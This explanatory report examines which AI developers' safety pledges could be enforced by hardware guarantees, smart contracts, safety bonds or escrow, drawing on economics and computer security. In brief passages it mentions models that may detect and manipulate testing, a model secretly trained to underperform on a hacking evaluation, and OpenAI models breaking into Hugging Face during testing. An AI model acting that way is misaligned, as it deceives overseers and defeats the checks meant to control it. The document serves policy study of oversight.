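# Which AI developer safety commitments could be made technically self-enforcing

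## The safety pledges AI developers have made

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will build, test, protect or release its models. Developers have made many since 2023, some alone and some jointly with governments. Most are voluntary, so the company can rewrite or ignore them. Whether code, hardware or cryptography could enforce a pledge depends first on exactly what the company promised.

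The most prominent recent joint pledge in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). President Donald Trump signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments as layers. In the bottom layer, companies should use internal controls to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended), watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that faults get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess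 the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

Three of the four commitments are about checking the first. As Mascellino reports it, the first has no number or test that a company could fail, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

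*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. (SpaceX is listed in place of xAI, which it owns.) Part of the accord is now easy to check, such as whether a company has an auditor by the end of the year. But Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the pledges are still voluntary.

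### Weights, compute and evaluations

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its output with what it should have produced, and adjusts the weights slightly. Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. Anyone with a copy and the necessary chips can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

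Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with a trillion weights that trains on ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is an attractive basis for rules because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is an imperfect guide to ability, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency together count as a ninefold "effective scaleup".

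An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, testers might ask a model to break into a mock company network. If it succeeds, it has the ability, but a failure tells the testers less, because the model may be unable to do the task, they may have prompted it badly, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Anthropic concedes the last possibility in its policy, where it declines to give guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

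### What the companies promise

Some pledges attach to a scaling threshold, a level of compute or capability at which the developer promises to act differently. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that automates AI research. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. The company will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. The second condition applies when Anthropic's staff "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with both the rate they would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial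 part of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so a baseline of 9× a year would become 81×.

This pledge is fairly exact compared with others, but it is still far from something a machine could measure directly. Someone has to decide what counts as aggregate capability and what is plausible, and the policy leaves those decisions to Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

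The consequences of crossing are also softer than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its own AI development, systematic alignment assessments and published risk reports with outside review. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. For the industry as a whole it recommends more, including a strong argument that even attackers with state backing could not cause catastrophe with stolen weights, but it says it cannot commit to those recommendations alone. (The rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026 withdrew an earlier promise to hold back whatever its rivals did.)

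OpenAI's best-known pledge, set out in its Preparedness Framework, is an evaluation gate in which test results determine the safeguards a model needs before the company goes further with it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, a rating that requires stronger safeguards.

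The gate therefore had some effect. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described only preliminary evidence about Astra and announced tighter security and monitoring. That same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework itself, and put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI sets the threshold, decides whether a model has met it, can rewrite the rule while a model is being tested, and bears the expense of interpreting the rule strictly.

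The stage at which a gate applies also matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A gate only at public release would miss the first two stages. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were undergoing an evaluation at the time.

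Anthropic promises to protect model weights from theft and leaks as part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its package of protections for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background produce chemical or biological weapons. The company writes that the details may change, "but we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". In 2024 it described the controls it was planning, in terms it called non-binding. Employees would need a hardware authentication device and authorisation from more than one person to access the weights, and their access would be temporary. Software can enforce these controls on employees, but not on the company, because the company runs the software.

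A developer can change the scope of such a promise by amending a footnote. Anthropic did so in May 2025, after which its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. Before then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Use restrictions are rules that a developer sets for its customers and undertakes to enforce. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced the version in force since 12 November. A new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", covers fake accounts, efforts to hide who is behind a message, and the building of tools for influence operations, whether political or commercial. Anthropic had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using its model Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news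 sites, all of which its older rules already forbade. Enforcement depends on detecting violations, which is hard here because a single post written for a fake account can look exactly like one written for a real account. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, Anthropic also extended its policy and safeguards to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

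Other pledges let outsiders examine a developer's systems. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors who will "independently evaluate model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". The protocols include a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication.

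Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions in the public version. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is an example. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer when the report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is redacted so heavily that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own executives and governing bodies decide whether the redactions go that far, although more than 200 employees see the full text and can object.

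### Whether companies keep their pledges

The most thorough scorecard covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that 16 companies signed between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the commitments, and looks for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

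The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest (13.3%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

Weight security scored lowest, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower figure can be right. The commitment has three indicators and no company met all three, so even if the five companies above zero had each met two, the average would be 20.8% (5 × 66.7% ÷ 16). Third-party reporting, meaning bounties for outsiders who find flaws, was next lowest at 34.4%. On individual indicators, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information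 with the government, and only Anthropic could show that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

Companies scored well on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. The highest-scoring category, at 92.2%, was watermarking and provenance (ways of marking AI-generated images and sound), but half the companies made no models that generate these, and several passed by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

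It is less clear how much this reveals about companies' conduct. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which is different from finding a breach. Only one of the eight commitments asked for public reporting, and a company can reasonably decline to publish how it guards its model weights. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is best read as the share of their promises that companies had shown they were keeping, as of two years ago. Actual compliance could be higher or lower, and outsiders cannot tell which because, as the researchers complain, the White House and the companies set up no way to monitor it.

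Outsiders need a published text even to score companies on their commitments. A White House meeting in August 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced another voluntary framework, but the government kept it private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Companies also judge their own compliance. In 2024 Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its first policy. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and outsiders know about them only because it published them. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly, it said, to avoid rushed work. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*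 (2026), Anthropic reported that, by its own judgment, it had met a goal it had set for testing its safeguards almost three months ahead of the target date.

Duball reports that The New York Times obtained OpenAI emails from the months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to that account, staff had raised security concerns, executives had pressed for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. A scorecard based on public documents would not include any of this.

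The pledges also keep changing. Anthropic's safety policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic keeps a public log of every revision, so readers can see the changes but can't block them.

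More outside testing would improve the evidence but would not resolve this last difficulty. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen mainly meant institutional tools, such as an obligation to fix what the testers find. A technical mechanism might do part of the same job if the company could not switch it off alone. How much of developers' current discretion over their own pledges could such a mechanism remove?

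## What it means for a pledge to enforce itself

Economists and computer scientists mean different things when they call a pledge self-enforcing. How much discretion a mechanism could remove depends on which meaning applies.

### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

In economics, an agreement enforces itself when each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, says a party stops complying if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No outsider judges violations or penalizes them.

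Suppose keeping a safety pledge is worth 2 units a year to an AI company because it reassures customers and regulators, while breaking it would bring a one-off gain of 10. At a discount rate of 10%, a benefit of 2 a year forever is worth 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 today, so the company keeps the pledge. If the company expects the benefit to last only three years, it is worth about 5 today, so the company breaks the pledge, even though the pledge's wording and the gain from breaking it are the same. A rival's progress could shorten that period or raise the gain at any time. Anthropic's old promise to hold back whatever its rivals did was especially vulnerable to this, because it made no exception for the situation in which the company would lose most by keeping it.

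In computing, an agreement enforces itself when a mechanism carries out its terms whatever the parties later want. A vending machine, for example, releases a drink once the coins are in, so the buyer and the owner do not need to trust each other. This works as long as breaking into the machine costs more than the coins inside are worth. Smart contracts are programs that do something similar with digital assets. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. A gatekeeping program would carry out an agent's action only after the agent supplied a machine-checkable proof that the action respects the agreed terms.

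In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explains why anyone would want to be bound like this. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so the seller can see that the buyer won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer gains by what Schelling calls a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

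Schelling points out that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because it allows them to borrow money and sign contracts. Similarly, an AI developer that could not quietly drop its safety pledge would give its rivals and regulators a reason to believe it.

A pledge is technically self-enforcing when a mechanism that the developer cannot remove on its own blocks a breach or penalises it automatically. This definition adds Schelling's irreversibility to the computing sense of the term. The economic sense still matters because a developer must first find the mechanism worth accepting.

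### Four grades of binding

A mechanism can hold a pledge more or less firmly:

- Blocked in advance: the forbidden act fails when someone tries it. For example, a chip halts a training run at an agreed number of operations.
- Automatically penalised: the act succeeds, but the developer loses something, such as a deposit, without anyone having to decide on a punishment.
- Provable afterwards: the act succeeds and nothing follows automatically, but outsiders can establish whether it happened.
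- Resting on trust: outsiders depend on the developer's word, or on inspectors, courts and employees to discover a breach and respond.

Only pledges in the top two grades are technically self-enforcing, but a high grade does not make a pledge valuable. For example, it might be easy to block training runs that exceed a compute limit before they start, but the limit would protect nobody if it were far above anything the company plans to train.

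Proving mostly concerns work already done, while blocking prevents a violation before it happens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second processor that can read everything going into and out of the chip. In a verification-only version, the guarantee processor would sign statements about past work, such as that training a model took less than some number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. In a version with rules, it would block the operation that would take a training run over the limit.

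*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats verification as a guarantee about "what has happened so far" and enforcement as a guarantee about the future. A company whose records show full compliance through June can still break its limit in July and stop producing records the same day.

A company can prove that its past computations were permitted only if it kept trustworthy records while the chips were running. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors who visited a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones.

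Proof can still restrain people by changing their incentives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the purpose of verification as assuring each party that the others are complying, so that its own compliance does not put it at a disadvantage. Petrie and colleagues give rough figures for when an agreement between states would hold on this basis. Others would have to detect a breach quickly enough that the state responsible had at most a 75% chance of winning the race. The participants would also have to put the chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and value winning no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

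With those numbers, a simplified calculation puts the value of defecting at 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, if the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0. Defecting is then worth about as much as keeping the agreement. This is Telser's condition applied to governments. Such an agreement could be stable, but a government that thought the danger smaller or the prize larger would do better to defect.

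### The five conditions

To block or automatically penalise a breach, a mechanism needs five things: a rule that a machine can check, authentic inputs, a control point that the forbidden act must pass through, no way around that point, and protection against removal by the developer alone. A pledge that meets only four of these conditions can still fail. The list and the four grades are this report's own, but most of their elements come from earlier work on bargaining, smart contracts and secure hardware.

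Many pledges contain no rule that a machine could check. Wang and colleagues summarize the 2023 White House commitments as giving companies a duty to "ensure their products are safe before public release". A release server that every model must pass through could not enforce this pledge, even with complete and accurate records and settings that the company cannot change, because no program can take a model and return true or false for "safe".

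Schelling noticed that bargains often have to substitute something observable for the thing the parties care about, as when an employer pays a salesman for sales rather than for skill and effort. A developer could likewise replace "safe" in its pledge with a maximum score on a named test of dangerous abilities. A machine could check the score, but the pledge would then cover only the dangers the test measures.

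A precise rule is no help if its inputs are false. Suppose a guarantee processor stops training whenever a model exceeds a fixed score on a test of hacking ability, and the developer has secretly trained the model to do badly on that test. The processor would apply the rule correctly to a misleading score. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem". Keeping the test's contents secret from the developer would help. The hardware might also verify that no such training took place, but this is hard without exposing private details of the model.

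The forbidden act also has to happen somewhere that the mechanism can stop it. A developer might pledge that nobody will use its model to break into a computer without the owner's permission. A machine could easily check a signed permission. But when a user asks the model to find flaws in a program, the chip performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, and any break-in happens later on a different machine. The chip could block every search for flaws, but that would block the repairs as well.

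The developer must also have no other way to get the same result. Guarantee processors might perfectly enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips that have them, while the developer does its largest training runs on ordinary chips elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforcement in only some data centres adds little to verification, because a company willing to break the rule openly would also be willing to move. A developer could also stay on the controlled chips and train several smaller models, each under the limit, to work together as one system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance somewhat, so a lower limit might compensate for this workaround.

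Finally, the developer must not be able to remove the mechanism on its own. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the power to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the owner can change the rules at will, a compute limit lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. A time lock on a bank vault avoids this problem because even the manager cannot open it, so threatening the manager achieves nothing. The researchers propose an equivalent for AI chips called a "binding commitment", in which the owner places the chips under a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot revoke them during that time. Other parties can verify that the commitment exists. Companies could renew before the period ended, so a failure to renew would give the others some warning.

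A pledge that a company cannot break alone may still offer little protection if someone else will readily help break it. In Schelling's house example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A second keyholder who always agrees with the company would be just as weak a safeguard, so it matters who holds the other key and what they would lose by giving way.

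The closest precedent for this scheme is the work on verifiable claims in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It describes how institutions (such as outside auditors), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as secure chips) can provide that evidence.

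Brundage and colleagues' standard for verification is easier to meet than self-enforcement, because people can weigh the evidence and it only has to make a claim likely or unlikely. In one of their examples, a developer claims it will assess the risks of publishing AI systems together with "appropriately qualified third parties". An auditor could investigate that by reading the contracts and interviewing the assessors, but no program could decide who is appropriately qualified. Verification can also only make a pledge "provable afterwards". Enforcement adds a control point, the absence of a way round it, and protection against its removal. Brundage and colleagues say that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not ensure responsible development.

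### Editable code, deletion and publication

A pledge does not enforce itself if the company that made it can change the mechanism that enforces it. For example, a company might program its training software to stop every run at 10²⁶ FLOP. Like the access controls that Anthropic planned for its weights, this limit would bind employees but not the company, because management could have engineers raise it at any time. Outsiders would therefore have to trust the company to keep its pledge, though the code would still prevent accidental breaches.

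The company could go further and publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the software that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Outsiders who later received the file could tell whether it was the original, but not whether the company had actually run it. To check that, they would need remote attestation, a statement signed by a chip about which software it is running. Continuous records of this kind could let outsiders verify afterwards whether the company had kept its pledge. Preventing a breach would also require chips that reject any change to the limit without someone else's consent.

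A pledge to delete data is harder to check, because the developer has to prove that no copies remain. Showing an auditor an empty disk doesn't rule out copies on other disks.

Research on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, solves part of the problem. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) describes a test in which users plant hidden patterns, called backdoors, in their data before handing it over. A model trained on the data responds to the pattern in a recognisable way, so users can request deletion and then check whether the response has gone. The test can give high confidence, but only about data that someone marked beforehand.

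Inspecting the model's weights would not prove that the provider had deleted the data. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023), training with or without certain data can produce identical weights. The provider could also put the data back in a later update. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) therefore proposes that the provider prove it carried out every update honestly, including those after the deletion.

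These methods all examine the model or its training, so a provider could pass them while keeping a copy of the data on another disk. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) explicitly excludes copied data and copied models from its scope. A stronger guarantee would have to begin before any copies existed. Petrie and colleagues describe hardware that encrypts a model's weights for particular devices and logs every transfer, so that a developer could prove that the weights had never left a known set of machines. If those machines then verifiably erased the only keys, any encrypted copies would be unreadable. If files have already been stored unencrypted on ordinary disks, others have to trust the developer's word that every copy has been deleted.

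In the reverse case, a promise becomes impossible to break even though no mechanism checks a rule or blocks anything. If a company promises that the public will always be able to run its model, and then posts the weights for anyone to download, it cannot take the copies back. In a similar example from Schelling, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. Until the company posts the weights, however, it can still break its promise to do so.

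The same irreversibility makes a promise never to publish a model's weights unusually hard to enforce. A penalty might deter the company, but neither a penalty nor proof of the breach would bring the weights back, so the only reliable protection is to block publication in advance. After publication, the developer also cannot enforce its use restrictions on other people's copies. The full danger may not be known until long after the first release, as Petrie and colleagues warn about irrevocable approvals of models.

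## Smart contracts and escrow

A penalty is automatic only if the developer hands over an asset before it has a reason to break its pledge. Otherwise someone has to collect the penalty afterwards, and the developer can contest it or refuse to pay. The developer can hand the asset to a program (a smart contract) or to a third party (escrow).

### How a smart contract works

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, considered the vending machine a forerunner of the idea and looked for other property that could have contract terms built into it, such as a car bought on credit. If the borrower stops paying, the car's digital lock gives control to the bank. Once the borrower makes the final payment, the bank permanently loses access. Szabo noted that such a program would need exceptions, for example to avoid locking out a driver on a motorway.

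Most smart contracts now run on blockchains. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare a blockchain to a public bulletin board to which people can add messages but from which they can't remove any. Many computers keep copies and follow a procedure for agreeing on the order of the messages. A developer could use one to back a safety pledge:

1. The developer publishes a program on the blockchain. Its rules might return a deposit on 1 January 2028 unless a named auditor reports a breach before then.
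2. The developer transfers the deposit to the program. From then on, the money moves only as the rules allow.
3. The auditor sends a signed message reporting a breach.
4. Every computer that checks transactions runs the program on that message. The rules are deterministic, so all of them get the same result.
5. The network records the new balances, and the developer has lost its deposit.

Blockchain networks charge fees for computation because many computers repeat the same work. A smart contract can cheaply compare dates, count signatures and move money, but it could not run a large AI model to test it.

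The developer cannot take back its deposit on its own unless it has kept special powers over the program. Many smart contracts have an upgrade key, which lets its holder replace the rules. A developer that held this key would be no more bound than one that can edit its own training software.

### The DAO

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on what to finance. Under the fund's published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in English.

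On 17 June 2016, an attacker began draining the fund. Fortune (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that checks your balance, pays out, and only then deducts the money. The attacker kept making new withdrawals before the deduction. The security company WithSecure (2016) put the loss at a third of the fund, or 3.6 million ether, then worth about $53 million. The developers had known about this type of bug, but one of The DAO's creators had written in a blog post that the fund was not at risk.

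Every withdrawal was valid under the program's rules, and the fund had no bank that could reverse the payments. Friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded, according to Fortune (2016).

On 20 July, most of the community adopted a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's software that is incompatible with the old version. The new software moved about 12 million ether, including money that the friendly hackers had secured, into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Buterin (2016) calls this transfer an "irregular state change" in *Hard Fork Completed*. Roughly 85% of miners (the operators whose computers added new blocks) accepted the change. People who objected could keep running the old software, and their version of the ledger survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic (BeInCrypto).

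So people can override code on a blockchain if enough of those who run the network agree. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-creator, calls these people its "social layer", according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. A pledge can still bind a developer, because the developer could not force such a change alone. But a developer that lost its deposit to a bug could not count on a rescue either. In 2016 the whole network had a stake in the outcome, because all the ether in existence was worth only about $1.5 billion, by Fortune's account, and the attacker had taken enough to destabilise the system. An AI company would have to persuade thousands of the people who run the network that its loss affected them too.

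### The oracle problem and incomplete contracts

The DAO's program had a bug, but it had the information it needed, because the balances and withdrawals were all on the blockchain. A safety pledge concerns events outside the blockchain, such as a training run or a theft, and a smart contract cannot respond to them until someone records them there. Whatever supplies those facts is called an oracle.

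Oracles can work well for share prices or flight delays. In a common design, several servers fetch the same data independently and a program combines their answers. Allen and colleagues explain that this gives authentic data as long as the dishonest servers stay below some fraction, such as a third. But authentic data can still be wrong. In their example, an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. A chip's signed statement about its software can also serve as an oracle, but it can only show which test program ran, not whether the test was good.

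A smart contract can check that a named auditor signed a report by 31 December, but it has to rely on the auditor's conclusion about whether a model is dangerous, because no website publishes the true answer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls smart contracts "inapplicable" without a reliable digital connection to the facts. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise limit automatic remedies to failures that a program can establish from records. For other failures, the parties need more evidence or must explicitly accept the risk.

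A large deposit also makes the oracle worth corrupting. A committee of nine that can tolerate fewer than a third of its members being dishonest is secure against two. A company about to lose $4 billion could offer three members $1 billion each and still save $1 billion if the bribes changed the result.

Even a perfect oracle could report only on the conditions written into the contract. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that real contracts leave important things out. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a power plant built beside a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in advance. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal. It can then charge the plant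 a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost even more.

A safety pledge tied to a single hacking test would leave the same kind of gap. The developer could keep its deposit after releasing a model that scores low on that test but can help make a biological weapon.

Hart's central question is who has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out. He calls this the residual control right and identifies it with ownership. Under a voluntary pledge, the developer has this right. If a smart contract has no upgrade key, nobody, including the developer, can change its terms, so a gap lasts until the contract expires or, as with The DAO, the network's users step in.

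Economists have argued about how serious this problem is. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole pointed out that parties who cannot describe future events may still contract well if they can foresee the possible payoffs, because the contract can have them report the details later. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored* describes Hart's 20-year search for the theory's foundations. Maskin and Tirole's objection seems weaker for AI, since developers and regulators disagree even about the range of possible outcomes.

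Venture capital contracts offer a partial solution. According to Hart, they often give investors control if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set figure, but don't specify what the investors must then decide. An AI developer could similarly agree that once a training run passes a certain size, an outside committee receives a key without which nobody can release the model. The committee would judge the danger, so a machine would need to measure only the size of the run.

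### How large a safety bond would have to be

A safety bond is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it breaks its pledge. Let G be the company's gain from a breach, p the chance of detection, and B the size of the bond. The company's expected loss from a breach is p × B, so the bond deters a company that cares only about money when

p × B > G.

If G is $2 billion and p is one half, B must be more than $4 billion. At exactly $4 billion, the company would expect to lose as much as it gained.

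This assumes that every detected breach leads to forfeiture. In practice, someone has to notice the breach and prove it to the oracle before the company gets its deposit back. If outsiders notice half of all breaches but can prove only half of those, the effective p is one quarter and the bond must exceed $8 billion.

Wrongful forfeitures also raise the required bond. If a company that keeps its pledge still has a chance q of losing the bond, a breach raises its expected loss by only (p − q) × B. With p at 50% and q at 5%, the bond must exceed about $4.4 billion. Few boards would volunteer for a bond that size when a company that kept its pledge would still expect to lose about $220 million.

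The gain from a breach is also uncertain and could grow quickly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss escrow as a way for the United States to reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a deposit large enough to matter today might be trivial to a country that had acquired such AI, and one of their suggestions is to increase the deposit over time. A company's bond could also become too small to deter a breach. If the company expected a forbidden training run to earn it $200 billion, the bond would have to exceed $400 billion even with p at one half.

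Another difficulty Patell and Guest raise is when to return the deposit. If the date is fixed, the depositor can break the promise after getting the money back. They therefore consider an asset that its owner can keep using while it is in escrow. A country could house many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. This might suit an AI developer better than a cash bond, because the developer needs the chips running anyway. But the host would have to be willing to lose a customer.

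### Who decides, and who gets the money

Whoever receives a forfeited bond has a reason to find a breach. One solution is to destroy the money, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes for companies that deploy AI agents. The company posts a bond, and the system burns it after verified harm from an authorised agent. In return, the company risks no more than the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. This cap gives companies a reason to join, but they pay nothing extra for harm beyond the bond's value. The scheme also still depends on someone to verify the harm.

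The catastrophe bond, the best-known financial model, works differently from a safety bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI in which investors put up the money and the developer pays them an annual fee. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors' money goes towards the damages. The developer's incentive comes from the fee, which would depend on an independent index of its safety practices.

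The proposal estimates an annual fee of 10% to 14% of the money invested. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. The fund would help victims, but it would deter little at first. For a developer with $100 million of cover, moving from the bottom of the fee range to the top would add $4 million a year, compared with the $2 billion gain in the example above. Insurance could also make a breach more attractive, because others would bear part of the damage.

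AI Frontiers proposes using both measurable events and court rulings to decide when funds are paid out. Court rulings are accurate but slow, while measurable events allow quick payment but may not match the harm that matters. Under the proposal, a specified technical failure would move the funds into escrow, and a court would later confirm liability before anyone is paid. A safety bond could work the same way, with the program freezing the deposit at once and judges or arbitrators then deciding whether the company had broken its pledge.

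A contract can also put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer could lose its deposit unless three of five named inspectors sign a statement of compliance by a fixed date, rather than only when someone reports a breach. Software can detect a missing signature, so hiding evidence would no longer protect the deposit. But an inspector could threaten to withhold a signature, and the developer could still mislead all five. Both designs automate the payment but still rely on trusting people to determine whether the developer complied.

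### Keeping retired models in escrow

Ordinary escrow works better than a smart contract when terms are vague, because a person can interpret them. Businesses have long used it for software. For example, a hospital that depends on a supplier's program may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt, so the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent in case other programmers need it to maintain the program. If the hospital claims that a condition for releasing the code has been met, the agent typically notifies the supplier, which can object and take the dispute to arbitration. Careful customers also have the agent build a working program from the deposited code, since a missing file could make the deposit useless.

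A similar arrangement would suit Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights, which is one of its more exact commitments. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models have morally relevant preferences. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

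Anthropic could still break this promise by deleting its copies. The promise would also lapse if the company failed, which is when a software customer would turn to the escrow agent. Anthropic could remove both weaknesses by encrypting the weights, leaving copies with several archives, and dividing the decryption key among people outside the company.

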